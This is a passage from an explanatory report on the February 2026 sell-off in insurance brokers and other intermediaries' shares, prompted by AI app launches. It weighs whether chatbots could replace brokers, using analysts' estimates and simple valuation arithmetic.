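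Investors may already have allowed for the bad news at Brown & Brown, whose shares were 41% below their high by 6 February. WTW's shares were near their high and had further to fall. In the note that Wells quoted, the investment bank TD Cowen similarly argued that months of pressure on shares across the sector should already have accounted for any harm from AI.

Rates and growth change over months, and neither changed on 9 February, but they could still have made the fall worse. Shareholders who expect growth to recover have a reason to buy when a price drops, and by February fewer people expected a recovery. The investment bank BMO Capital Markets calculated that brokers underperformed the market by more than 10% over two days. If those days were Friday and Monday, brokers had already begun to lag slightly behind the market before either app made the news.

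### The falls in other industries

Three more industries followed the brokers that week.

| Date | Industry | News that day or shortly before | Falls on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Wealth managers | Altruist's tax planning tool | Raymond James 8.8%, LPL 8.3%, Schwab 7.4%, Ameriprise 6.2% |
| 11 February | Commercial property services | Hardly any | Cushman & Wakefield 14%, Newmark 13.4%, CBRE 12%, JLL 12%, Colliers just over 11% |
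| 12 February | Freight | Claims by Algorhythm | Landstar 16%, CH Robinson 15%, Kuehne + Nagel 13%, DSV 11%, DHL 4.9% |

On Tuesday Altruist, a private company that supplies technology to financial advisers, added a tax planning tool to Hazel, its AI platform. Shares in Schwab, Raymond James and LPL had their worst day since April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI* suggests that shareholders were looking for threats after insurance broker shares fell the day before. Altruist had built the tool for human advisers to use, though, and *The Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) argued that Schwab and the others had more to fear from Altruist as a fast-moving competitor than from AI replacing advisers.

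Even less news prompted Wednesday's selling in commercial property. The figures in the table come from Bisnow's *5 Major Brokerages' Stocks Plummet Amid Fears Of AI Impacts*. In a report carried by The Edge Singapore, Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch called the drop excessive given how little news there was. He said the risks from AI were real but had not changed since the day before. CBRE fell again on Thursday, and at that day's low it had lost 26% in two days, according to Bisnow's *AI Scare Trade Wipes Out Billions From Commercial Real Estate Stocks*. A month later, the German broadcaster DW described these property companies' valuations as largely stagnant since the fall, whereas they might have recovered after a simple panic.

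Algorhythm, the company behind Thursday's fall in freight shares, had sold karaoke machines until the previous August and had a market value of about $6 million. It said its software had raised customers' freight volumes by more than 300% without a matching increase in staff, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Panic Hits Trucking, Transport Stocks* (2026). SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* reports the falls in the table and a 6.6% drop in an index of American trucking shares. Algorhythm had also claimed a 70% cut in empty lorry miles, but it did so on Monday, so the claim was not new when the shares fell on Thursday. Even so, *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty* (Assis, 2026) quotes an analyst at Evercore ISI who called it "the best and only reason" he had heard. The S&P 500 had risen on the day the brokers fell. On Thursday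 it fell 1.6%, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, so the wider market accounts for a small part of the freight companies' losses.

Shares fell by similar amounts in response to a tax tool for advisers, a karaoke company's white paper and almost no news, so investors can't have been calculating how much income each product would take from each company. In *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*, Towfighi quotes Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who told clients that the market was in "shoot first, ask questions later mode".

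Investors were less random in which shares they sold than in which news they reacted to. Insurance brokers, wealth managers and property brokers all earn fees or commission for advising on or arranging other people's transactions. CH Robinson and Landstar, which arrange freight and mostly use other people's lorries, fell more than twice as far as the trucking index. In Europe, DSV and Kuehne + Nagel, which also mainly organise transport, fell more than twice as far as DHL, which has a large delivery network of its own. Investors seem to have gone through the stock market looking for intermediaries whose shares they could sell.

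Research on the sell-offs suggests the same, though none of the studies gives a separate result for insurance brokers. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, which found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of Anthropic's plugins. Brokers fit that description because they sell advice and paperwork. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported that software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. It also reported that individual shares became much more volatile while the main indices stayed fairly calm (BIS, 2026), as one would expect if investors were selling some industries and buying others.

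Investors in financial companies had previously reacted more favourably to AI news. The research firm Prometeia studied S&P 500 companies around 13 AI events between May 2025 and February 2026. In the ten days after these events, financial companies' returns averaged 0.33% below expectations, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*. After events between 2022 and 2025, they had averaged 0.32% above. These averages are much smaller than the brokers' losses on 9 February, but they cover many companies and events, and the change from positive to negative is more interesting than their size.

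Some evidence suggests that investors also sold shares in companies that AI could help. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* looked at the three trading days around 24 February, after Anthropic had promoted its tools for updating old code. Companies paid to maintain old systems, such as IBM and Accenture, could lose work to these tools, and their shares lost 6.4% relative to a group of software companies. But shares in banks, payment companies and insurers that run such systems lost 2.6%, although cheaper updates should save them money. The sample was only 31 companies, and the paper calls the results exploratory.

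Other companies gained on 24 February, when Anthropic showed more business tools, including one that brings financial data from FactSet into Claude. This time Anthropic presented an established company as a supplier to its AI. FactSet's shares rose 5.9% and Salesforce's 4.1%, according to CP24's *World shares are mixed after heavy selling of potential AI losers* (2026).

Insurify's and Tuio's announcements are still the best explanation for why brokers fell on that particular Monday. But the property companies lost more than most of the brokers did, on a day with hardly any news, so the brokers could well have had a similar fall that month without either app.

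## Could a chatbot replace an insurance broker?

A chatbot connected to insurers' prices can already do most of an agent's work for a driver renewing car insurance. For a company with several kinds of insurance, AI can handle much of the paperwork, but it lacks data on what similar companies paid last month, has no influence over insurers and can't compensate the client for a mistake. A business that runs an AI service could offer all three, but it would then be a broker itself. The big brokers therefore have more to fear from rivals built around AI and lower commissions than from clients who buy direct.

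### A broker's work, task by task

*Insurance Distribution* (Klauber, Hirsch and Bass, 2026), a report for the investment bank William Blair, gives the example of a company that pays $500,000 a year for six types of cover. It has general liability insurance for harm to other people, property insurance, and an umbrella policy that pays when a liability claim exceeds the limits of the policies beneath it. It also insures its directors and officers against lawsuits, its computers against cyberattacks and its workers against injury.

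A driver who pays $2,000 a year for insurance generates far less commission than this company. *AI in insurance* (Shanker, 2026), an article from Bank of America's research arm, puts a typical agent's commission at about 15%. At that rate, the driver's agent earns $300 a year and the company's broker earns $75,000.

| Task | Driver | Company | What AI can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding insurers | Many insurers supply prices to comparison services | Insurers' willingness to take each risk changes during the year | All of it for the driver; for the company, it lacks unpublished information |
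| Filling in forms | One questionnaire | Several applications, with accounts, payroll and past claims | Nearly all of it, with a person confirming the answers |
| Comparing terms | Mainly price, limits and excess | Long contracts that must fit together | Nearly all of it, though an expert should check the important clauses |
| Designing cover | A few standard choices | How much risk to keep and how much to insure | Explains the options, but has no private data on similar companies |
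| Negotiating | None | Price, limits and exclusions | Exchanges information and offers, if the insurer will deal with it |
| Contesting a refused claim | Usually modest sums | Sometimes millions of dollars | Drafts the argument, but can't put commercial pressure on the insurer |
| Answering for mistakes | The licensed agent | The broker and its liability insurer | Nothing; the business that runs the AI has to answer |

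AI has changed form-filling the most. Older software could process information in a fixed format, but brokers get much of their information in emails and PDFs, and every insurer lays out its loss runs (records of a client's past claims) differently. Klauber and colleagues write that AI agents can read loss runs in any layout and fill in a standard application from the client's own documents. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani powered Tuio's app, told Divine that some businesses now connect ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot to their accounting, payroll and contract software. The AI answers the insurer's questions, and an employee only has to confirm the answers.

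AI can also compare policies. In January, Shanker wrote that it was already good at comparing a hundred policies and explaining the differences. Besides ranking prices, a model that reads the company's contracts can spot gaps in coverage. For example, if the company's general liability policy stops paying at $1 million and its umbrella policy starts at $2 million, the company has to pay the $1 million in between. Aon told investors that its own AI had cut the time for a policy check from 48 hours to 30 minutes.

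Designing the cover depends more on private information. The company's finance chief may want to know whether similar businesses buy higher limits or bear more of each loss themselves. A large broker can answer from its other clients' anonymised records. A general chatbot can explain the trade-off but has no such records. Finding insurers also depends on private information. Klauber and colleagues point out that a company sees its own renewal once a year, while a big broker's staff see hundreds. The staff learn which insurers are withdrawing from a type of risk, and which underwriters have the authority to negotiate rather than just quote from a rate sheet.

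If an insurer refuses a $10 million claim, AI can check the refusal against the policy and draft a reply. A broker can do that too, and has more leverage because it brings the insurer many other clients. If the broker caused the problem by arranging the wrong cover, the client can sue, and the broker's errors and omissions insurance may pay. Someone who relied on general advice from a chatbot would find it much harder to recover the loss.

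The driver needs hardly any of this. In the 11 states covered by the second version of Insurify's app, the driver needed the company's website for little except the purchase itself, but was still buying through an intermediary. EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT* warns insurers that comparison sites got into the chatbot early and could come between insurers and their customers there, as they do on the web.

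### The case for replacement

Julien Bek of the venture capital firm Sequoia made the most ambitious argument for replacing brokers in March 2026. In *Services*, he distinguishes a "copilot", a tool that a company sells to professionals, from an "autopilot", which does the professional's job so that the company can sell the result to the customer. An insurance copilot would help a broker compare policies, while an autopilot would arrange a business's insurance itself, and the broker would lose that client.

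Bek thinks autopilots will succeed first where the work is mostly "intelligence", which follows rules, however complicated, rather than "judgement", which takes experience and taste. Bek considers insurance broking almost pure intelligence, because policies for ordinary businesses are highly standardised and the broker adds little beyond "shopping across carriers and filling forms". By this account, the broker in the table does only the first three tasks, which AI already does well.

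Bek gives two more reasons for targeting brokers. Brokers' clients already pay an outside firm for a finished result, so they can switch to an AI service by changing supplier, without dismissing staff. And tens of thousands of small brokers do the same work, so no single firm controls access to customers. Bek also expects AI companies to collect examples of good judgement as they serve clients, until their systems can make those judgements too. A start-up could begin with liability policies for shops and work up to policies for factories.

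Sequoia invests in one of the start-ups that the essay recommends, so it would profit if Bek were right. The essay also exaggerates a little by calling insurance broking, at $140–200 billion, the largest market on its list. The same list puts management consulting at $300–400 billion.

J.P. Morgan's analysts described a scenario, summarised by Wells, in which customers begin and end their search for insurance inside an AI platform. They see more prices and switch insurer more often, so the companies selling to them have to compete harder. Insurance agents would suffer most at renewal. Shanker describes local agents who know their customers from church or the health club and earn a commission each year for a cursory renewal. A personal AI agent could keep searching in the background and alert its owner when another insurer offered the same terms for much less. Many customers renew because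 they don't bother to shop around, and the AI agent would remove nearly all the effort of doing so.

However, J.P. Morgan did not expect human agents to disappear. It expected them to sell insurance alongside AI for now. It thought the leading personal lines firms could build their own AI agents, though they would have to spend more on marketing directly to customers, which would strain their cash flow.

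Vullierme extends the argument to businesses. Vullierme told Divine that brokers survived the internet because business customers had to supply complicated information and found made-to-order policies hard to compare, and that AI removes both difficulties. In Vullierme's example, an Iowa pet food distributor with $10 million in revenue has an AI agent that describes the business to an insurer's AI agent over the Model Context Protocol, the standard that also connects apps to ChatGPT. The insurer's agent could ask about warehouses or past claims, and the buyer's agent could look up the answers in the company's records. The two agents put together an offer, and a person at the company approves it.

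Vullierme says this is now possible for every kind of risk, and that some businesses already use purchasing agents that look for new quotes at each renewal. But Vullierme gave no example of a commercial policy that two AI agents had negotiated from start to finish, and WaniWani sells software for connecting insurers to AI. The protocol only carries the messages, so an insurer must still decide what its agent may offer, and an agent that can only quote from a rate sheet can't negotiate. Even Vullierme considers complex commercial insurance safe for the next few years and talks about what AI will be able to do in ten years.

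CFin, a financial services research centre, forecasts that 45% of the insurance market could pass through AI by 2035, according to Edison Group's *Edison explains*. Brokers, agents who work for a single insurer and insurers' own direct sales would all lose a substantial share of the market, while online platforms would keep theirs. If the forecast is right, AI would mostly move customers from one intermediary to another.

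### Start-ups built around AI

Investors have put large sums behind such predictions. AI-focused companies received 66% of venture funding for insurance technology in 2025 and 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from Gallagher's reinsurance arm cited by Klauber and colleagues. Three start-ups come up repeatedly in the debate about brokers.

| Company | Business | Recent funding |
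|---|---|---|
| Harper | Broker for small businesses | $47 million, February 2026 |
| WithCoverage | Arranges insurance for businesses for a flat fee | $42 million, January 2026 |
| Corgi | Insurer that sells directly to small businesses | $106 million, May 2026, at a value of $2.6 billion |

Harper's founders, Dakotah Rice and Tushar Nair, originally planned to build a copilot. According to pmfevals' *neofirms between saas and services*, they spent months applying for insurance jobs and getting inside brokerages to learn the work. Then they dropped the tool and opened a brokerage. Selling software would have earned them part of a broker's technology budget, whereas a brokerage earns the whole commission.

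WithCoverage charges clients a fixed fee instead of taking commission. A broker on commission earns more when the premium rises, and may earn more from one insurer than from another. Shanker writes that agents often place business with an insurer that pays them better instead of the one offering the best value, and that customers can't easily see what the commission costs them. A fixed fee removes that conflict of interest, regardless of how good WithCoverage's AI is. Sequoia's *Partnering with WithCoverage* says that hundreds of companies have switched and that the start-up is expanding into construction and aerospace. Those industries have complicated risks, so the expansion will be a useful test of Bek's claim that AI can move up from standard policies.

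Harper and WithCoverage both act as intermediaries between the buyer and the insurer, so a client who moves to one of them has only changed brokers. Of the three companies, only Corgi threatens to remove the broker from the sale. Its value doubled within weeks in the spring of 2026. But after its latest funding round it said it would sell more through partners, and in June it announced a partnership with SVB.

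Some small businesses can already buy insurance from an insurer's chatbot. Fortune reports that Next Insurance, which belongs to the German reinsurer Munich Re, has a chatbot on its website that sells commercial policies and puts them into force without a human agent. It is a better precedent for selling insurance without a broker than Insurify's app is.

Next was also one of the previous generation of start-ups that set out to displace established firms. Klauber and colleagues note that Next, Newfront and Vouch all sold for less than their peak valuations. They say larger insurers bought them, but Newfront's buyer was WTW, a broker, which then made Newfront's chief executive its head of AI.

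### Reasons to keep a broker

Klauber and colleagues reply directly to Bek, but the two sides are partly discussing different customers. Bek writes about standard policies from small brokers. Klauber and colleagues use the example of a Fortune 500 company's risk manager, and they accept that AI creates openings among small businesses, which have simple risks and standard forms. The two sides disagree about the companies in between, such as the one that pays $500,000. William Blair does business with companies it writes about, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

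Some reasons for keeping a broker come from the insurance market and would remain however good AI became. An insurer offers only its own policies and prices, and covers only some risks. If a company needs six types of cover, one insurer will rarely be best for all six, so the company needs someone to compare several and make the policies fit together. This is a good reason not to buy directly from insurers, but it isn't a reason to choose a human broker over Harper or WithCoverage.

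Brokers' private knowledge is a better defence for the established firms. Evercore's analysts, whose note Wells quoted, argue that brokers' data and scale get clients better terms than they could get by going direct. Competitors can't copy this by buying a better language model, because the useful information comes from handling thousands of renewals and insurers don't publish it. The same goes for influence over claims, which depends on how much business a broker brings to the insurer. A start-up could build both, but it would need many clients first.

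The law will also continue to require somebody to answer for bad advice. Evercore points out that a client who buys directly from an insurer saves the commission but risks having too little cover. The company in the example would save up to $75,000 a year but risk an uninsured loss in the millions. This is again a reason to have a broker of some kind, but an AI-based broker can hold a licence and buy errors and omissions insurance too.

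Klauber and colleagues also argue that insurers won't sell direct to businesses because they would need a sales force for every region, industry and type of cover. Insurers pay commission only when a policy is sold, whereas they would have to pay salespeople every month. This argument has long held, but it depends on salespeople being expensive, and Next's chatbot can serve another florist for almost nothing. AI weakens it considerably for simple commercial policies, though insurers would still have to pay to attract customers.

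Other objections depend on the current limits of AI and its users. KBW told clients in February that ChatGPT's insurance apps only generated leads for personal lines, and that commercial clients would need an actual adviser for a long time because their insurance is complex. The second version of Insurify's app has already made part of that assessment out of date. Complexity also protects brokers less than private data does, because AI is steadily getting better at handling long contracts and unusual cases. In July a columnist in Carrier Management (2026) predicted that chatbot apps would have no noticeable effect on insurance distribution, even for cars and homes, and called the experience of using them "still a nightmare", but developers can fix that.

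Trust may change more slowly. On an earnings call reported in Coverager's *Gallagher*, Pat Gallagher, chief executive of the broker Gallagher, said small business owners lacked the confidence to choose insurance online even if ChatGPT recommended it. He recalled hearing the same predictions about the internet. Speaking to Divine, Meyer Shields of KBW also made that comparison, and estimated that direct sales still account for only about 7% or 8% of American home insurance after three decades online.

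Three decades of slow change are some evidence that chatbots won't replace brokers quickly, but chatbots can do more than the earlier insurance websites. A website in 2005 showed prices and left customers to work out which policy they needed, so they took their questions to an agent. A chatbot can answer those questions itself. A better reason to expect slow change is that clients rarely leave their brokers. Klauber and colleagues put the large brokers' retention rates in the low-to-mid-90% range. Even if every departing client chose an AI-based rival, which is very unlikely, the brokers would lose only 5% to 10% of their clients a year.

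### Could insurers cut commissions?

A broker could keep all its clients and still lose income if insurers paid it less for each one. On Chubb's earnings call of 22 April (Chubb, 2026), Shields asked whether brokers' savings from AI would give Chubb a chance to pay less for distribution. Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, replied, "Pick your moment and at the right moment, it does." He called the cost of intermediaries excessive in many parts of the business and expected technology to lower it in the longer term. He insisted that he was not attacking brokers, whom Chubb regards as partners.

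Greenberg was most critical of managing general agents, which sell policies on insurers' behalf. Earlier in the call, Greenberg said that most of them earn money by volume and bring insurers lower prices and higher commissions. Greenberg's letter to shareholders, reported in Intelligent Insurer's *MGAs under fire as Chubb CEO slams multi‑layer broking, late claims*, described them as a bad bet in most cases. One policy can pass through a retail broker, a wholesale broker and a managing general agent, and each takes a share of the premium. Cutting out one of these layers would hurt Ryan Specialty more than Marsh, because Ryan Specialty works as a wholesaler and runs managing general agents. Brown & Brown is also exposed, since about 40% of its revenue comes from wholesale broking and similar programmes.

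Klauber and colleagues doubt that insurers can force commissions down. Large brokers' commissions have stayed at roughly the same percentage of premiums for two decades, despite new technology and frequent complaints from insurers. No insurer is big enough to change the rate alone, and brokers could send their clients elsewhere if one tried. In a soft market, insurers need the brokers' business more than usual. The largest clients, who care most about price, often pay fees already, so there is less commission to cut.

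The twenty-year record is good evidence. The point about the soft market is weaker, because soft markets end, and Greenberg was talking about the longer term and waiting for the right moment. Chubb is also developing other ways to reach customers. Its online platform connects with more than 250 partners, including banks and financial technology firms, according to Insurance Business' *Chubb CEO signals significant workforce reductions as AI strategy accelerates*. Those partners are intermediaries too, but selling through them would make Chubb less dependent on the big brokers.

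Clients could also put pressure on brokers. Klauber and colleagues imagine a finance chief who pays a broker $800,000 a year and refuses to end a ten-year relationship to save $50,000. That seems realistic, but the saving is only about 6%. If AI removed much of the labour and a rival offered the same service for $500,000, many finance chiefs would at least ask their broker to match it. Farah Ismail of WTW told Divine that AI could make applications so easy that a buyer sends its account to 12 brokers at every renewal. According to Fortune, Bank of America's analysts expect that AI could push down prices for complex business by making the market easier for large clients to understand.

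If the broker's commission on the $500,000 account fell from 15% to 12%, the broker would earn $60,000 instead of $75,000, a fifth less. It would need to cut its costs on that account by $15,000 to keep its profit unchanged.

### How much business is at risk?

Independent agencies and brokers place more than 60% of American property and casualty premiums, and about 87% in commercial lines, according to Insurance Business' *TD Cowen*. If commercial lines make up about half of all premiums, independents place roughly a third of personal premiums. Most of the rest goes through agents who work for one insurer or through direct sales, which are much more common for car insurance than for home insurance. Personal lines are therefore easier for AI to take over, but independent agents and brokers have a smaller share of that market to lose.

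To estimate how many policies are simple, Bank of America's analysts looked at six insurers that serve households and small businesses: Progressive, Travelers, Hartford, Cincinnati Financial, Hanover and Selective. Fortune reports that the six paid independent agents more than $15 billion in commissions in 2025, mostly for low-complexity business. The analysts thought customers might bypass agents and brokers for 10% to 20% of the business they now handle. A broker that investors expect to grow by 3% to 7% a year might grow by only 1% to 5%.

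The $15 billion measures what agents of all sizes earn from these insurers, and nobody expects AI to take all of it. Shanker, who also worked on the estimate, had suggested in January that policies costing less than $75,000 a year were most at risk, and acknowledged that there was effectively no early evidence of a shift. That threshold would include some policies bought by businesses much larger than a florist. The company paying $500,000 for six policies spends an average of about $83,000 on each, so some of them probably cost less than $75,000. But if an AI service took over only the cheaper policies, someone would have to make sure they still fitted with the others.

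Gallagher has suggested that its exposure is far smaller. Tracy Dolin-Benguigui, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Divine that Gallagher had identified, at its March 2026 investor day, $500 million of premiums from households and very small businesses. It considered $200 million of this more susceptible to AI. Dolin-Benguigui said that came to about 1% of Gallagher's global revenue after accounting for commissions.

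Those numbers are inconsistent. Gallagher's adjusted revenue was $14.8 billion as of March, according to Quartr's *Arthur J. Gallagher (AJG) Investor presentation summary* (2026), so 1% of that would be $148 million. To earn $148 million from $200 million of premiums, Gallagher would need a 74% commission.

| What the figure might mean | Gallagher's income at risk | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
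| $200 million of premiums, at 15% commission | $30 million | 0.2% |
| $500 million of premiums, at 15% commission | $75 million | 0.5% |
| $200 million of revenue | $200 million | 1.4% |

Most likely, the $200 million was revenue and "premiums" was a slip. Two summaries of the investor day, MarketBeat's *Arthur J. Gallagher Investor Day* and Quartr's *Arthur J. Gallagher (AJG) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026), cover Gallagher's AI plans at some length, but neither includes the $200 million or the $500 million. On any of these readings, the exposure is under 2% of revenue.

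If the low end of Bank of America's range applied to Gallagher, almost $1.5 billion of its revenue would be at risk. Much of the gap between the bank's figure and Gallagher's probably comes from where each company draws the line between simple and complex insurance. Gallagher counted households and "micro-commercial" clients, while a $75,000 policy can belong to a fairly large business. Insurance Times considers small commercial risks and standard personal policies fairly exposed, and mid-sized companies much safer.

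Acquisitions make it harder to tell how much simple business the big brokers handle. MarshBerry, which advises brokers, writes that standard personal insurance makes up a tiny percentage of the more sophisticated firms' revenue. Bank of America's analysts object that the big brokers have bought hundreds of small agencies, and many small accounts with them, and that their published figures don't show how many. Gallagher alone completed 33 mergers in 2025, including the purchase of AssuredPartners, itself a large broker. Gallagher knows more about those accounts than any outside analyst, but it also has a stronger incentive to call them safe.

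## Was the fall an overreaction?

Most analysts who commented on the fall called it an overreaction, usually because they expected AI to take little commercial business from brokers in the next few years. But most of a share's value comes from profits after that. On ordinary assumptions, WTW's 12% fall would have been about right if AI slowed the company's growth by two percentage points for seven or eight years. In February nobody had good evidence for such a slowdown or could rule it out.

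### The analysts' verdicts

By Tuesday 10 February, several investment banks had told clients that the selling had gone too far. In the notes that Wells collected, Goldman Sachs called the average fall of about 9% "overdone" given the brokers' business prospects. KBW saw a significant overreaction, especially for commercial brokers. BMO did not expect brokers' revenue to drop by anything close to 10% in the next one to two years.

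TD Cowen also called the fall an overreaction and recommended buying the shares. It said AI was changing too fast to rule out harm to brokers, but it expected any harm to be gradual and modest, and said AI would also cut brokers' costs. TD Cowen still favoured brokers in October (Rosanes, 2026, *Brokers favored as P&C pricing splits along property-casualty lines*).

Brian Meredith of UBS thought traders were overreacting and told clients that Marsh, WTW and the personal lines agency Goosehead were attractive at their new prices, as Alpert reported. Barclays upgraded Gallagher and WTW in March. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Disruption Fears Overdone, Says Barclays* (2026) adds that WTW's share price implied a deterioration that "the numbers simply have not yet shown". But the latest numbers covered the last quarter of 2025, before Insurify launched its app, so they could hardly have reflected any deterioration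 caused by it.

Cindy Chen of CreditSights told Ross that the fear that AI would replace brokers in their core business was "probably overdone". Large and mid-sized clients often need custom solutions, and Chen did not think AI could design those "at this point". Chen's colleague Josh Esterov was more cautious, saying that AI's use in insurance could only grow because today's AI is "the worst it'll ever be". Even so, Esterov expected people to stay involved in selling complicated products, such as life insurance with long-term guarantees, because the industry had had almost no success selling them online.

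Ross Broadfoot of RBC called the challenge from Insurify "overstated", but was discussing British price comparison sites. Sharecast News' *Mony Group tanks on AI app fears* (2026) quotes the same note and reports that Mony's shares were down 15.6% at one point that morning. The remark is therefore weak evidence about Aon or WTW.

Insurify's two chief executives played down their product. Giorgos Zacharia told Ross that the market's response was possibly an "overreaction". A month later, Snejina Zacharia told Insurance Journal that it was an exaggeration, and predicted "an evolution" in which customers who want a human agent keep one. In the same interview, however, Giorgos Zacharia said, "We are barely scratching the surface." Insurify gains from attention, but it had little reason to frighten the industry, because it depends on insurers' cooperation and had been meeting insurance executives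 who wanted to use its technology.

Banks often do business with the companies their analysts cover, for instance by arranging acquisitions or selling their bonds. The analysts may still be right, but agreement among half a dozen banks is weaker evidence than half a dozen independent opinions would be.

### Bank of America's dissent

Bank of America has the same kind of conflict but reached the opposite conclusion. In early March its analysts argued that brokers' share prices still did not reflect the risk from AI. According to Fortune, the sector was trading at 22 times its free cash flow for the past year (the cash left after running costs and investment). Including debt, the companies were valued at 15 times their EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

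Brokers' shares had fallen 24% from their peak valuations a year earlier, but the analysts said this had only returned them to pre-pandemic multiples. They also thought brokers' published earnings overstated their profitability, because brokers constantly buy other firms and often leave the cost of absorbing them out of "adjusted" profits. If those costs recur every year, the shares are more expensive than they look.

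The analysts did not expect a sudden collapse. They compared brokers with print advertising, which Google and Facebook took about 20 years to shrink. They rejected the comparison with self-driving cars, which investors had feared too early, because a chatbot needs no expensive new infrastructure. Insurance Journal's *AI Disintermediation* (2026) compares the $15 billion of simple business that the analysts identified with total American commissions and broker fees of more than $100 billion. Most of the industry's income was therefore outside their estimate, though they had looked at only six insurers.

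J.P. Morgan took a position between the two camps. It called the episode a "thought experiment for an AI world" and considered the threat to human brokers in personal lines credible over time.

### What a 12% fall implies

Analysts can disagree this much because a share's price depends on profits many years away. A simple formula shows how much the price depends on them. The examples that follow are illustrations, not estimates of what any broker is worth.

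$$P = \frac{C_1}{r - g}$$

Here $P$ is the price of a share and $C_1$ is the cash it will earn for its owner next year. The discount rate, $r$, is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and taking the risk. The growth rate, $g$, is the constant yearly rate at which that cash grows forever. The formula works only if $r$ is larger than $g$.

We use a discount rate of 8%, which is not unusual for an American company. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calculates in *Data Update 5 for 2026* that 80% of American companies had a cost of capital between 5.26% and 9.88% at the start of 2026. The cost of capital combines the returns that shareholders and lenders require. We set growth at 5%, the middle of the 3% to 7% revenue growth that Bank of America thought investors expected from brokers.

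If a share will earn $3 next year, it is worth $3 ÷ 0.03, or $100. Suppose the price drops 12%, to $88, while next year's $3 and $r$ stay the same. The difference between $r$ and $g$ must then be $3 ÷ $88, or 3.4%, so $g$ must be 4.6%. An investor who expected growth of 4.6% for ever instead of 5% would therefore have been right to pay 12% less. After ten years of this slower growth, the broker's cash flow would be only about 4% lower than at 5% growth.

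Even with no change in expected growth, the price would also have fallen by 12% if investors had become less sure about the brokers' future and required a return of 8.4% instead of 8%.

Assuming 5% growth forever is optimistic, and it makes the price very sensitive to small changes in expected growth. At that rate, the share would be worth 35 times the past year's cash flow, well above the 22 times that Bank of America reported. With a discount rate of 8%, a multiple of 22 implies growth of about 3.3%. A 12% fall in the price would then lower implied growth to about 2.7%, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 under the 5% assumption. Both reductions are much smaller than the usual error in forecasts of a company's long-term growth.

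### Revenue in the next two years

BMO was very probably right that brokers' revenue would not fall by 10% in a year or two. Clients rarely leave their brokers, and the February apps could not sell a policy. But the same formula shows why we can infer little about the share price from this.

Imagine that the $100 share earns nothing at all for two years and then carries on as if nothing had happened. Its owner loses $3 next year and $3.15 the year after. Because money due later is worth less today, we divide the first amount by 1.08 and the second by 1.08 squared:

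$$\frac{3}{1.08} + \frac{3.15}{1.08^2} = 2.78 + 2.70 = 5.48$$

Losing two years of cash flow would lower the value by about 5.5%. With growth of 3.3%, the loss would be 8.5%, still less than WTW's fall. BMO's forecast therefore covers only a small part of that value, and BMO said it could not predict the long term.

Trevor Jones, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, also thought the shares were "oversold", but his explanation of the fall weakens BMO's comparison. In Snape's *OpenAI sparks a distribution reckoning for insurance*, Jones calls the fall "a structural narrative, not an earnings story". He says investors were asking who would control the first contact with customers if people began their search on an AI platform. MarshBerry similarly reads the fall as a sign of where buyers expect value to move, rather than a judgment on near-term trading. If that is what investors were pricing,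 this year's revenue can't show that they were wrong.

TD Cowen later made a better case by valuing the brokers' cash flows directly. In March, the bank assumed that free cash flow would grow by about 7.5% a year for five years and by 1.5% a year after that (Mixides, 2026, *TD Cowen: AI likely to augment rather than replace insurance brokers*, Reinsurance News). On those assumptions, the shares were worth an average of 19% more than their price.

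The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 8%, TD Cowen's growth rates imply that a share is worth about 20 times its past year's cash flow, slightly less than the 22 times at which Bank of America said brokers were trading. At 6.5%, they imply about 26 times, 19% more than 22. Reasonable people could therefore use the same growth forecast and disagree about whether the shares were cheap. The comparison doesn't show that TD Cowen made a mistake, because the two banks may measure cash flow differently.

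### A small chance of a large loss

Most of the analysts described what they thought would probably happen, but investors pricing a share also have to allow for less likely outcomes. If they see a 24% chance that AI will destroy half of a broker's value, and a 76% chance that it will do no harm, the expected loss is 0.24 × 50%, or 12%.

An investor could therefore agree with KBW that commercial clients will probably need human advisers for a long time and still pay 12% less for WTW. But this assumes that investors had not already priced in the risk. If they already saw a 10% chance of such a loss on Friday, they would have needed to raise their estimate to about 33% to justify the 12% fall.

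The fall was large for a response to one car insurance app that had been available for only six days. It is easier to defend if the announcement drew investors' attention to a serious risk to brokers that they had not considered before, even though the app did little to create that risk. Goldman Sachs did consider this the first clear case of AI worries affecting brokers.

### From lost revenue to lost profit

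A broker can also lose a larger share of its profit than of its revenue. Klauber and colleagues put the average operating margin of the five largest brokers at 30.2% in 2025, after the companies' usual adjustments. A broker with $100 of revenue and $70 of costs makes $30 of profit. If it loses $1 of revenue to AI and can't cut any costs, its profit drops to $29, a loss of about 3.3%. It would lose 12% of its profit if its revenue fell by only 3.6%.

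The effect is larger if Bank of America is right that adjustments overstate the brokers' earnings. If the true margin is 20%, losing 1% of revenue cuts profit by 5%.

Assuming that a broker saves no costs when it loses revenue is harsh over several years, because a broker with fewer clients needs fewer staff. If costs fell in line with revenue, losing 1% of revenue would reduce profit by only 1%. AI could also cut the cost of serving the clients who stay. Saving $1 raises profit by the same 3.3%, which is why TD Cowen insisted on counting the benefits. Meyer Shields of KBW went further, telling Divine that the gain to brokers from faster work "far exceeds" the loss from the few people likely to buy without an agent.

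Brokers may not keep all of these savings, because competition could force them to pass some on to customers. Goldman Sachs warned that insurers' savings from AI could also eventually go to the people they insure.

### When the fall would be too large or too small

The table compares several possible futures with WTW's 12% fall. It uses a discount rate of 8% and normal growth of 5%, and assumes that the shares were fairly priced on the Friday before. In the rows about revenue, the broker has a 30% margin, loses the revenue permanently and doesn't reduce its costs.

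| Effect of AI on the broker | Loss of value | A 12% fall was |
|---|---|---|
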